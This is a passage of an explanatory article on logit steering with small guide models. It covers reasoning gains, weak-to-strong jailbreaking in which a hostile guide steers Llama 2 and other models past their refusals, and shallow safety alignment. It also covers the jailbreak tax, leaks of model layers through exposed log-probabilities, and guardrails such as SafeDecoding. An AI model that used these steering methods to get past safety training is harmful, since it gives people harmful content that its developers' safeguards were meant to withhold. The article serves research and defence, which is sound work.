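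*RAST* gives one reason a small guide might be enough. The researchers took solutions by a 32-billion-weight reasoning model and fed them token by token to the base model it came from, a member of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 2.5 family. The base model's first choice for the next token matched the solution more than 95% of the time. The mismatches were concentrated where the reasoning model began to check its work or try another approach. A guide that can prompt the large model at those points may not need to do the mathematics itself.

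In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) steered the same 32-billion-weight base model with guides of 1.5 billion weights. The tuned guide was trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1 model. Averaged over six tests in mathematics, science and coding, the large model alone scored 35.0%, the guide 33.1% and the steered model 42.5%. In one polynomial problem, the large model answered 55 and the guide 100. The steered model tried several approaches, caught its errors and found the correct answer, 15.

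Longer answers alone do not explain the gain. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues inserted a word such as "Wait" whenever a model tried to stop writing. Its answers grew longer, but it often just repeated its conclusion, and accuracy did not improve.

Still, steering closed only 30% of the gap to a 32-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had trained directly on about 800,000 reasoning examples. On the 2025 AIME, an American competition for school students, the steered model scored 19.2% and the small guide alone scored 18.8%, a difference of one correct answer in 240 attempts (eight at each of 30 problems).

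The guides also worked on other developers' models, after the researchers matched each token to the one with the most similar spelling in the other vocabulary. A 32-billion-weight model from LG gained the most, 25.9 percentage points on a set of 500 mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues also tried training the guide further on mathematics problems that either it or the large model had got wrong. Most of the mathematics scores rose, but the coding score fell from 54.1% to 52.4%.

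### The size gap

The *RAST* experiments paired guides of several sizes with large models of several sizes. For each pair, the table shows what share of the gap between the large model and a directly trained one was closed by steering, averaged over six mathematics tests.

| Size of guides | 7B large model | 14B large model | 32B large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45% | 37% | 27% |
| 7B | – | 84% | 63% |
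| 14B | – | – | 85% |

(The 27% corrects one entry. The paper gives 84.1% for one of the six tests, but its own scores work out at 32.5%.)

Steering recovered more when the guides were closer in size to the large model. The 1.5-billion-weight guide was also handicapped by training with a different prompt format, which may explain some of the difference between the rows. It does not explain the decline along the top row, where the guide stays the same.

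The averages also obscure that steering works less well on hard problems. With the 14-billion-weight guides, it closed 95% of the gap on a general set of mathematics problems, but only 62% on the 2024 edition of AIME. The 32-billion-weight model scored 3.3% on AIME without steering, 18.3% with it and 27.6% after direct training.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a larger guide worked better. Replacing the 1.5-billion-weight tuned guide with a 7-billion-weight one raised the steered model's score on the 2024 AIME from 22.5% to 35.8%. The comparison leaves out the larger guide's own score, so it is unclear how much the 32-billion-weight model contributed.

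A guide that is too weak can make the large model worse. In *On Giant's Shoulders*, Fan, Lu and colleagues (2024) used guides with 1.1 billion weights to steer a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion. At a steering strength of 1, accuracy rose from 6.9% to 16.9% on grade-school arithmetic and from 36.4% to 48.7% on trivia, but fell from 46.1% to 31.5% on TruthfulQA and from 51.3% to 39.9% on MMLU. The tuned guide scored 29.0% and 37.3% on the last two, so steering lowered the large model's scores most of the way to the guide's.

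The guide in the GPT-3.5 experiment was about as inaccurate, at 37.2%, but it helped, probably because it had learned news that GPT-3.5 had not been trained on. The 13-billion-weight model, by contrast, had already learned much more about exam subjects than its 1.1-billion-weight guide, and the steering formula applies the guide's changes whether or not they are improvements.

Guides with 7 billion weights caused no such losses. They raised the base model's average over five tests from 29.9 to 44.4, but the tuned guide alone averaged 44.1. Direct tuning raised the base model's average to 47.8.

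### Choosing the steering strength

The usual strength is 1, and most results change little when the strength is adjusted moderately. *RAST* reports good accuracy from 0.3 to 1.5 on one set of mathematics problems, and Zhang and colleagues found that 1 worked best among the values they tried. When Liu and colleagues varied the strength from 0.2 to 2 on TruthfulQA, truthfulness kept rising, but informativeness peaked at 0.4. They think stronger steering made the model more likely to decline to answer, which avoids false claims but gives the reader less information.

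Fan and colleagues chose a new steering strength at every token. They searched for the value, generally between 0 and 2, at which steering shifted the large model's predictions about as much as training had shifted the small model's, as measured by KL divergence. This did better than fixed strengths of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. With the 1.1-billion-weight guides, it restored much of the lost accuracy on MMLU (to 48.3%) and some on TruthfulQA (to 37.1%). Both scores were still lower than without steering.

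The adaptive method closes about 90% of the gap to direct tuning with 7-billion-weight guides and about 28% with the smaller ones, calculated in the same way as the other gaps in this section. Fan and colleagues report 96.4% and 72.9%, but they divide the steered model's average score by the directly tuned model's, which gives credit for points the base model already had.

Steering at any strength cannot supply an idea that neither the guide nor the large model can produce. In one failure that Zhang and colleagues describe, the steered model set up a geometry problem correctly but missed the insight needed to solve it. Steering kept pushing it to continue, and it repeated the same derivation for more than a thousand tokens before guessing. In another failure, the model correctly worked out that a position in a game was winning, then listed it as losing a few lines later. This mistake hid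 a simple pattern, and the model went back to checking positions one by one until it ran out of space. Zhang and colleagues suggest lowering the steering strength whenever the text starts to repeat itself.

Another option is to have a small tuned model write the first part of an answer and let the large base model continue alone. *Well Begun is Half Done* (2025) describes this method and argues that a base model can produce a good answer if it has a good opening to follow. This fits the earlier finding that steering changes the first few tokens most. But when Liu and colleagues steered only the first few tokens, the benefit was limited because the base model tended to fall back into endless repetition. A good opening may determine whether and how a model answers, but some base models need steering throughout to finish the answer properly.

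## Why is safety training exposed to a hostile guide?

Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. If steering gets a large model past those tokens, the model tends to continue as if it had never been trained to refuse. A hostile guide is a small model that complies with harmful requests. Its scores differ from those of its safety-trained version mainly at the same few tokens, where the large model's refusal begins.

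### Refusals depend on the opening

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this pattern shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They gave 330 harmful instructions to the 7-billion-weight chat versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, and GPT-4 judged the answers. Llama 2 began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable".

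A few words like these are enough to make a model without safety training look safe. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers made its answers begin with "I cannot", the rate fell to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1%. The longer opening cut the rate for the base version of Gemma from 85.4% to 1.0%. After pretraining alone, these models seldom go on to help once an answer opens with a refusal, so safety training needs to do little more than make that opening likely.

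The reverse also holds. The chat version of Llama 2 gave almost no harmful answers when it started from scratch. When it was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and with forty tokens, in 57.0%.

The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{harmful opening}) \times P(\text{harmful continuation} \mid \text{harmful opening})$$

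Suppose a base model opens harmfully 70% of the time and, when it does, continues harmfully 90% of the time, so 63% of its responses are harmful overall. Training that cuts the rate of harmful openings to 0.1% but leaves the continuation rate unchanged lowers the overall rate to 0.09%, and the model will pass almost any ordinary test. But anything that raises the rate of harmful openings back to 70% also brings the overall rate back to 63%.

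Chance alone can sometimes get past safety training. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 a hundred times each, without a jailbreak. A judge that rates the quality of answers counted half of the requests as successes, although some of the model's answers were incoherent or irrelevant.

Measurements of KL divergence are consistent with this account. Qi and colleagues compared the chat and base versions of each model along harmful answers and found a much larger divergence at the first few tokens than later. *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model with a version that had lost its refusals through further training. Averaged over 500 answers, the divergence was high at first and then fell. The two models shared about half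 of their ten most probable tokens at the start and more than 60% later, so the tokens that lead to a harmful answer are often already among the safe model's most probable.

A falling divergence is weak evidence by itself, because any two models may agree more as the text gets longer and there are fewer sensible ways to continue it. The experiments with imposed openings are more convincing because they tested the effect of changing the opening. Zhao and colleagues also found that the 13-billion-weight chat model diverged more from the compliant small model than the 7-billion-weight one did. They take this as a sign that stronger models resist better, but models of different sizes would differ somewhat anyway.

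### Why training changes so little later on

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the examples that models learn from. People writing example answers for supervised fine-tuning don't naturally start to help and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises what would follow one.

The mathematics of training also suggests that nearly all the learning happens at the opening of a refusal. The usual loss for a token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, and the push on that token's logit is $1 - p$. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, the push is 0.98. Once "I cannot" is in place, the model may already give the next word a probability of 0.95, so the push is only 0.05.

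*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a more general result for supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. The first training update leaves the model's predictions late in an answer close to the base model's. The next update therefore starts from almost the same predictions and also changes them little, and the same reasoning applies to every later update. The result concerns standard training examples, but developers can add examples in which the model refuses partway through an answer.

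### Steering Llama 2 past its refusals

With a hostile guide, the guides' ratio is higher for tokens that open a compliant answer. In the first toy example, swapping the guardrail guides' roles would raise the probability of "Sure" from 0.114 to 0.70. As the answer grows, the two guides' probabilities converge, so their ratio approaches 1 and the large model generates the rest with little steering.

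Zhao and colleagues tested this on the 520 requests in AdvBench and the 100 in MaliciousInstruct. The models date from 2023, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. A separate model, trained on human preferences between answers, assigns the harm score, and a higher score means people would probably like the answer less.

| Model | AdvBench: complied (%) | AdvBench: harm score | MaliciousInstruct: complied (%) | MaliciousInstruct: harm score |
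|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B hostile guide alone | 96.5 | 3.36 | 99.0 | 3.14 |
| 13B chat model | 1.3 | 1.12 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 13B chat model, steered | 99.4 | 3.85 | 99.0 | 4.29 |
| 70B chat model | 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.0 | 0.77 |
| 70B chat model, steered | 99.2 | 3.90 | 100.0 | 4.30 |

Steering raised the 70-billion-weight model's compliance with harmful requests from 0.2% to 99.2%, so it almost completely stopped refusing. This does not show that steering made many more harmful answers available, because the small guide already complied with 96.5% of the same requests. The large model mostly improved the quality of the answers. The steered model's harm score was 0.54 higher than the guide's on AdvBench and 1.16 higher on MaliciousInstruct. GPT-4 rated a sample of the answers from 1 to 5 and also scored the steered model higher, with 4.07 against the guide's 3.47 on AdvBench and 4.22 against 3.66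 on MaliciousInstruct.

It is harder to tell how much better the answers were. The steered 70-billion-weight model scored almost the same as the steered 13-billion-weight one, though it knows a good deal more. Either the requests did not require that extra knowledge or the scores could not reflect it. In the paper's example of increased harm, GPT-4 scored the guide's answer about tax fraud 4 and the steered model's answer 5. The printed part of the steered model's answer says that people commit tax fraud by filing false returns or none at all, and that the authorities punish it. It is more explicit than the guide's answer but would be little use to a criminal.

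Zhao and colleagues also argue that the large model does more than copy the guide, because the two models' answers had few phrases in common. But the answers scored 0.79 to 0.87 on a measure of similarity in overall meaning, where 1 means identical. Both results are hard to interpret without the same figures for two answers from a single model.

Steering also brought several chat models from other developers to attack success rates of 99% or more, but some of them already complied with most harmful requests without it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends reading any attack success rate beside the rate of unsafe answers without an attack. On AdvBench, InternLM's 20-billion-weight chat model complied with 92.1% of requests before steering, and Baichuan's 13-billion-weight model with 67.7%. InternLM's model also added little to the harm its small guide could do alone. It had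 a harm score of 4.99 on AdvBench when steered, compared with 4.89 for the guide alone, and on MaliciousInstruct the guide scored slightly higher than the steered model. The clearest evidence that steering can overcome safety training comes from the Llama models, including the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, which complied with more than 95% of the MaliciousInstruct requests when steered.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Emulated Disalignment*, reported that a related technique roughly doubled the harmfulness of pretrained models without any training.

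### From a success rate to real harm

Zhao and colleagues counted an answer as compliant if it contained none of the phrases on a list of refusals. Nguyen and colleagues show that this kind of test can greatly overstate an attack's success. They tested attacks that used translation on three open-weight models, with 50 AdvBench requests. The success rate was 96.0% by the refusal-phrase test and 2.7% by the judge that rates quality. Of 50 final answers from one model, 31 were just the request translated back into English.

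The steering results cannot be that hollow, since the harm scores rose along with the compliance rate. But both measures are based on how an answer reads. How much it would help someone do harm depends on whether it is correct, whether the person could have found the information elsewhere, and whether they could act on it. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, point out that even human judges need considerable expertise to tell whether an answer is correct, and that a language model used as a judge may not have it.

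Acting on the information may be the hardest part. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a large randomised trial in which novices attempted complex tasks in a physical biology laboratory. Exploratory analyses suggested that language models helped them start and get further through the protocols, even where the models did not raise the share of tasks completed in the time available. Participants with and without the models rated YouTube as more helpful than any individual model. According to the study, strong results on tests of knowledge may overestimate the effect on laboratory work. The trial covered only models from mid-2025 and one kind of practical skill, so it provides little evidence about harms that need only text, such as fraud or harassment.

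### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak can also make a model less competent. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, the 2024 paper that introduced the StrongReject judge, found signs of this in two tests where refusal was not an issue. One test applied jailbreaks to harmful requests given to a model without safety training, and the other applied them to harmless questions given to a safety-trained model. The jailbreaks that most increased a safety-trained model's willingness to answer also tended to lower the quality of answers in these tests.

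Nikolić and colleagues turned the idea into a measurement, which they call the jailbreak tax. They needed questions with known answers and a version of the model that would answer them freely. So they took harmless subjects, such as school mathematics, and made models refuse them. Then they applied eight jailbreaks and checked the answers. The tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

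$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

The second accuracy counts only questions that the jailbroken model answers, so refusals don't count as wrong answers. A tax of 0 means that the model is as accurate as before. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights originally solved 93.9% of a set of grade-school problems. One jailbreak imposed a tax of 91%, which left about 8% of the model's answers correct.

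The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92% across the experiments, with no clear relation to the success rate, so two jailbreaks could get past refusals equally often but leave the model with very different abilities. In one test, the researchers reworded sums about ordinary objects to be about bombs or drug trafficking, which triggered the existing safety training of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some jailbreaks got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%. The researchers used similar sums about unicorns and magic potions as a control, so the strange wording alone does not explain the loss.

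The tax is calculated only from answered questions, so if a jailbreak gets a model to answer the easy questions but not the hard ones, the model's accuracy can look better than before and the tax can turn negative. The measure is therefore most informative when the jailbreak's success rate is high.

Nikolić and colleagues found that the tax was no smaller for larger versions of Llama, but a newer Anthropic study found a smaller tax for more capable Claude models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on several Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its score on average, while the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could think at length. The two studies' results may differ partly because they used different jailbreaks. Nineteen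 of the 28 in the Anthropic study disguised the request in a code, which the smaller models often failed to decode. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the tax when arguing that a model is safe to release.

These taxes come mostly from prompts that make the task harder by disguising the question or burying it in a story. Steering can leave the prompt unchanged, so it should avoid that problem. However, a weak guide can lower a large model's performance towards its own, as the 1.1-billion-weight guides did on exam questions. But a hostile guide's influence should fade after the opening of the answer, so the large model would still do most of the reasoning.

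### Newer models

In *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration*, Lu, Guo and Kong (2026) found that simple steering succeeded less than 30% of the time on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with stronger safety training. A refined method matched the success rate of its small unaligned helper. In separate mathematics tests, the refined method reduced a Llama model's accuracy little or not at all. Better training can evidently stop simple steering most of the time, but it does not remove the underlying exposure.

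Other studies suggest that safety training is still shallow in models released since Llama 2. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models refused AdvBench requests after a harmful answer had already begun. Several open-weight models, including one from the gpt-oss family, refused nearly every request when no answer had been started, but fewer than 10% after 25 tokens of a harmful answer. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% at 100 tokens. The test looked for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so it would miss a model that changed the subject without saying no. However, a fall from nearly 100% to less than 10% is too large for that alone to explain.

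*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found little sign that reasoning models do better by reconsidering a request before they answer. It tested four open-weight reasoning models with up to 20 billion weights. A simple classifier that used a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning could predict whether the final answer would be a refusal, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88% (the average of the accuracies on refusals and on compliant answers, so guessing gives 50%). The first token itself was almost no help in predicting a refusal.

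The researchers also cut the reasoning off after the first fifth and generated several final answers from that point. These answers nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. With reasoning switched off, 70% to 97% of requests still got the same verdict, depending on the model and the type of request. Where reasoning did change the verdict, it made models refuse more of both harmful and harmless requests, or fewer of both, so they improved on only one type.

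This resembles shallow alignment but is not quite the same finding. If the request alone determines the outcome, every continuation will have the same outcome whatever its first tokens are, and a guide that changed those tokens might achieve little. Ri and colleagues did not force the model to begin its response differently, so their results do not show whether a hostile guide could reverse the decision.

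There is even less evidence for the leading closed models. The experiments by Zhao, Zhou and Lu and their colleagues all steered open-weight models, and an outsider would need access to a closed model's scores to repeat them there. The low jailbreak tax on Claude Opus 4.6 was measured with prompt attacks and multiple-choice questions. Zhu and colleagues ran a preliminary test on a longer task, using a version of the same model without refusal training as an agent. A subset of the jailbreaks cut its performance by 40% on average. Steering might reduce performance less than those prompts did, or its small errors might build up over hundreds of steps, and tests on short answers cannot show which.

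## Who can steer a model this way, and what does it add to existing risks?

To steer a model from outside, a person must be able to add the difference between the guides' scores to the large model's scores before each token is chosen, and the model must then continue from the text so far. Whether they can do this depends on their access to the model.

| Access | Scores the user sees | Score changes the user can make | Steering |
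|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | All | Any | Possible |
| Hosted service with some scores or adjustments | A few per step | Limited | Partly possible |
| Hosted service that returns only text | None | None | Impractical |

### Three degrees of access

With downloaded weights, the only obstacle to steering is the hardware. The successful experiments with hostile guides all used this kind of access.

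A hosted service in the middle row may return some of the model's scores. The customer can then add the difference between the guides' scores and choose the next token, but has to send the partial answer back for the model to continue. The GPT-3.5 experiment was limited to one-token answers because the service did not continue partial answers. Even with a service that does, a 500-token answer would take 500 requests.

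Other services let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens (called logit bias). Customers don't need to see the scores to do this, because the steering formula only adds to them. But a logit bias normally stays fixed for a whole reply, whereas the difference between the guides' scores changes at every token. A fixed adjustment seems to be a poor substitute. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research in which forcing Llama 2 to open with "Sure" succeeded as an attack only 33% of the time, compared with about 99% for their own guides.

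Zhao and colleagues also say their attack applies to closed models that return partial scores, but they left testing this to future research. The claim is plausible, since DExperts steered GPT-3 through OpenAI's service in 2021. But that service returned 100 scores per step, and the target was toxic text from a model with little safety training.

Logit steering is impractical, though not impossible, if a service returns only text. A customer could repeat a request many times, estimate the model's probabilities from the replies and apply the guides' difference to the estimates. But a token with a probability of 0.001 would appear only about once in a thousand tries, so a single step could take thousands of requests. The service would also have to continue half-written answers. Prompt-based jailbreaks are much easier because they need only text.

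### What exposed scores reveal

Providers had reasons other than steering to restrict scores. In March 2024, two teams showed that scores reveal part of the model itself: Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, and Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

Both teams exploited the last step of the model's calculation. By then the model has reduced the text so far to a list of $h$ numbers, written $g$. It multiplies this list by a fixed matrix $W$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

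$$z = W g$$

The model's width, $h$, is much smaller than its vocabulary. GPT-4 had a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while the first Llama models had widths between 4,096 and 8,192. The logits therefore can't vary independently.

Suppose a model has a width of two and the three-token vocabulary from the first toy example. Suppose also that $W$ makes the logit of "Well" always equal to half the logit of "Sorry" minus half the logit of "Sure". One prompt might give "Sorry", "Sure" and "Well" logits of 4, 2 and 1, and another might give −2, 4 and −3. If we plot each prompt's three logits as a point in space, all the points lie on the same plane. A plane has two dimensions, so an observer with enough points can work out that the width is two. The observer can also learn a good deal about $W$ from the position of the plane.

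Carlini and colleagues used this to extract the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, up to a linear transformation, for under $20. They learned that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 for under $200 and estimated that extracting its final layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI confirmed the GPT-3.5 width and asked them not to publish it.

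Finlayson and colleagues measured GPT-3.5's width as between 4,600 and 4,650, but published an estimate of about 4,096. They made this informed guess because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs would have inflated the measurement.

More recent work finds other leaks in much shorter lists of scores. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, used 20 log-probabilities to tell which number format a model uses for its logits. *What do your logits know?* (2026) trained simple classifiers on a model's scores to predict attributes the query wasn't about, and they succeeded. With only the top 20 scores, the classifiers were less accurate but still did better than chance on many attributes.

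None of this amounts to stealing a working model. Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer and saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, because those are not simple multiplications. They also saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing that one layer. They left open whether such attacks are a greater threat to developers than distillation, which means training a new model to imitate an existing model's outputs.

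Still, Google and OpenAI limited requests that combine log-probabilities with logit bias, which makes the attack considerably more expensive but does not rule it out. According to the team's blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its service after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Anthropic was never vulnerable, because it had not offered logit bias.

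Carlini and colleagues also consider a simpler defence, removing logit bias altogether, but they warn that this would end several legitimate uses, such as proxy-tuning and emulated fine-tuning. Harmless steering of a hosted model depends on the same options that leak information about the model.

### What the main providers expose now

As of late 2026, OpenAI still documents both options in *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its two main interfaces for generating text. A customer can request log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position and can add any value from −100 to 100 to the logits of chosen tokens. Adding −100 should ban a token, and adding 100 should force the model to choose it. But support varies by model, and the most capable models no longer return log-probabilities.

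OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 without log-probabilities or an adjustable temperature, according to its *Changelog* (2026). OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to drop any request for log-probabilities unless they have switched the model's reasoning off. They can switch it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They can't in GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol or the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models. If the rule on log-probabilities also covers the 6.2 models, customers can't get log-probabilities from them.

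The restriction is older than GPT-6. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, listed log-probabilities and logit bias as unsupported for earlier reasoning models such as o3.

OpenAI also withholds the text of a model's reasoning, which would limit steering even if the scores for the final answer were available. In the open-weight models that Ri and colleagues tested, the decision to refuse was largely predictable before the reasoning began. An outsider who could adjust only the final answer would be intervening after that point, though nobody seems to have tested whether this would still work.

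Google's Gemini 2.0 returned log-probabilities, which Zhang, Rando and colleagues used to identify its number format. In the 2025 experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 continued harmful answers, which suggests that Anthropic then let customers write the beginning of the model's reply. This exploits the same weakness in safety training as logit steering, but it is a different method because the customer can't influence the scores after the opening. Both findings concern older models, and providers change these options often.

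Companies that host other developers' models sometimes give users more access to the models' scores. The technical specification of one service from Weights & Biases, which sells tools for AI developers, includes both log-probabilities and logit bias. Restricting access to an open-weight model's scores would achieve little, because a determined user could download the model and run it elsewhere.

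### What steering adds when the weights are public

People who have a model's weights can already remove its safety training by fine-tuning it. Zhao and colleagues note that a small number of harmful examples is enough, and that researchers have done the same to ChatGPT through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. So steering an open-weight model at most makes misuse cheaper or quicker, and does not make anything new possible.

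Training a small guide to steer a large model takes less computation than fine-tuning the large model itself, as the 15-fold difference in training time between LoRA on the large model and the small guide suggests. This is a fairer comparison than the one Zhao and colleagues use to argue that steering takes much less computation. They count about 100 backward passes (the calculations that work out how to change the weights) for fine-tuning and none for steering, which leaves out the fine-tuning that produced the hostile guide in their main experiments.

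Against this, steering costs more every time the model is used. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as generating one. Suppose the large model has $N$ weights, each guide has $n$, and the training text has $D$ tokens. Training only the tuned guide instead of the large model saves computation in proportion to $3(N-n)D$, and running two guides adds $2n$ for every token generated. The saving is used up after

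$$T = \frac{3\,(N-n)}{2n}\, D$$

generated tokens. With a 70-billion-weight model and 7-billion-weight guides, $T$ is 13.5 times $D$. If the training text were as long as a novel, about 100,000 tokens, training the large model directly would become the cheaper choice after about 1.35 million tokens of output. The less training a change requires, the less steering saves, and removing refusals requires very little.

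Memory may matter more than computation. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, needs 800 gigabytes to run. Ordinary full training also has to store gradients and other running totals, which often brings the total to about 16 bytes per weight, or 6,400 gigabytes. Steering the model with a pair of 7-billion-weight guides adds only 28 gigabytes to the 800. But LoRA also avoids most of the extra memory that full training needs, so someone with enough hardware to run the model is often not far from being able to fine-tune it.

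The design of newer models can also reduce the advantage. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. The two guides would add 3.5% to the computation per token if the 400-billion-weight model used all its weights, but 35% if it used only 40 billion. The large model would need the full 800 gigabytes of memory in either case.

So the saving is probably too small to matter to a well-funded group. It matters more to someone who can briefly rent enough hardware to run a very large model but lacks the money or skill to train one. Such people exist, but they would still need a small model that steers the large one toward harmful output, and they could instead wait for someone else to publish a fine-tuned version of the large model.

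A more distinctive advantage of steering is that attackers can reuse the small guide models. Fine-tuning has to be repeated for each new model, but a guide pair can in principle steer any model that shares its vocabulary, and byte-level steering removes even that condition. This could shorten the time between a model's release and its misuse. However, the weak results of simple steering on gpt-oss-120b suggest that old guides may not work well on models with better safety training.

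Steering would add more to the risk from closed models than from open ones, because users can't freely retrain closed models. If a service returned scores for many possible next tokens and continued partial answers, outsiders could use steering to get around refusals that they might not otherwise be able to bypass. OpenAI's restrictions largely prevent this on its strongest models. Where steering is still possible, the provider sees every request and can filter the model's output.

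### Should providers share scores?

Liu and colleagues, who helped develop steering, encouraged model developers to share output probabilities "at a minimum", so that customers could adapt models to their own needs while the weights stayed private. This would help, for example, a hospital that wants a large model to follow its own conventions but can't train one.

Scores can also reveal what a provider has changed. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the plane on which a model's logits lie works as a signature. They found that an output from one saved stage in the training of Pythia, a family of open models, fitted that stage's signature but not those of the stages just before and after. If a hosted model's signature changes, the provider has probably retrained it. If the scores change but the signature doesn't, the provider may have altered a hidden instruction or retrained only part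 of the model. The same test could expose a company that breaches the licence of someone else's open model by selling access to it, though the company could evade the test with light fine-tuning.

Customers get little warning when log-probabilities become unavailable. In a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one customer reported that requests for them had started failing in the past few days. Another found that GPT-5.1 returned several alternatives for each token, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 returned a server error when asked for more than one. Nobody in the thread could tell whether this was a fault or a new policy.

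The case for closing access to scores is that they help competitors distil a model and, as Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge, can help outsiders reconstruct hidden prompts. Finlayson and colleagues still think the benefits outweigh the harms, since distillation and prompt reconstruction were already known threats and a model's width, which scores also reveal, is of little use to a competitor. But the harms they weighed in 2024 did not include steering a hosted model past its refusals. The signature test is also awkward for their position because it needs scores for a large part of the vocabulary, so the limits that make it expensive to steal a layer also make it expensive to check a signature.

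As a compromise, Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens, which would still let customers block unwanted words. They also consider adding noise to the scores, which would make them less useful, and limiting the number of requests with logit bias for each prompt, which would require the provider to track all its users' queries.

None of these would give an auditor full scores, but a provider could share them with approved organisations only. OpenAI already limits access to GPT-6 Rosalind, its model for biological research, in this way. Doing the same with scores would help researchers and auditors much more than ordinary customers, who would still have to trust the provider's claim that the model hadn't changed.

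## Can a small safe model serve as a guardrail for a large one?

A provider that runs its own model can steer it towards refusing by using a safety-trained small model as the tuned guide. In the simplest test, part of the proxy-tuning experiments, Liu and colleagues measured how often base versions of Llama 2 added to a list of hateful statements. The 70-billion-weight model wrote toxic text 67.4% of the time on its own and 0.0% of the time when a 7-billion-weight guide pair steered it. Steering cut the 13-billion-weight model's rate to 0.1%. Given statements about disabled people, the 13-billion-weight model added an insult on its own, but with steering it replied that it could not agree with such beliefs.

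The earlier DExperts method reduced toxicity less, but on a stricter test, in which one toxic continuation in 25 tries counted as a failure. Neither test included attempts to bypass the guardrail, and a model that refused every request would have scored perfectly on both. A useful guardrail has to stop jailbreaks and still let harmless requests through.

### Correcting the first two tokens

When a jailbreak succeeds, the tokens that would begin a refusal usually remain among the model's more probable candidates. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a guardrail that makes those tokens more probable. Its tuned model, called the expert, is a copy of the protected model with a little extra safety training, so it is not small.

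Training the expert takes under a minute. The researchers collected 36 harmful requests in 18 categories, had the model answer each one twice, and kept the answers that GPT-4 recognised as refusals. They then used LoRA to fine-tune the model on its own refusals. Refusals written by someone else would have shifted the model's preferred opening words, and the expert and the original model might then have shared few sensible first tokens.

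During decoding, the program runs both versions and lists the most probable tokens of each, lengthening the lists until they share at least five. It gives each shared token the score

$$s(i) = p_{\text{original}}(i) + \alpha \, \big(p_{\text{expert}}(i) - p_{\text{original}}(i)\big)$$

with α set to 3. This adds differences between probabilities rather than logits, and the original model serves as its own reference. Suppose the original model has the large model's probabilities from the earlier guardrail example, and the expert has the tuned guide's. "Sure" then scores 0.70 + 3 × (0.10 − 0.70) = −1.10, and "Sorry" scores 2.00. A negative number can't be a probability, but the main experiments simply took the highest-scoring token, so only the order mattered.

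After two tokens, the program drops the expert and the original model finishes the answer alone, so the method relies on shallow safety alignment.

Xu and colleagues tested the guardrail against six published jailbreaks. The average attack success rate fell from 83% to 4% on Vicuna, a 7-billion-weight chat model with weak safety training, and from 10% to less than 1% on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model. Scores on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of following instructions, fell slightly, from 6.70 to 6.63 for Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 for Llama 2. Each token took 7% longer to generate with Vicuna and 3% longer with Llama 2. Vicuna's expert scored 3.46 when it ran alone because it refused many harmless requests, so handing control back after two tokens preserves most of the model's usefulness.

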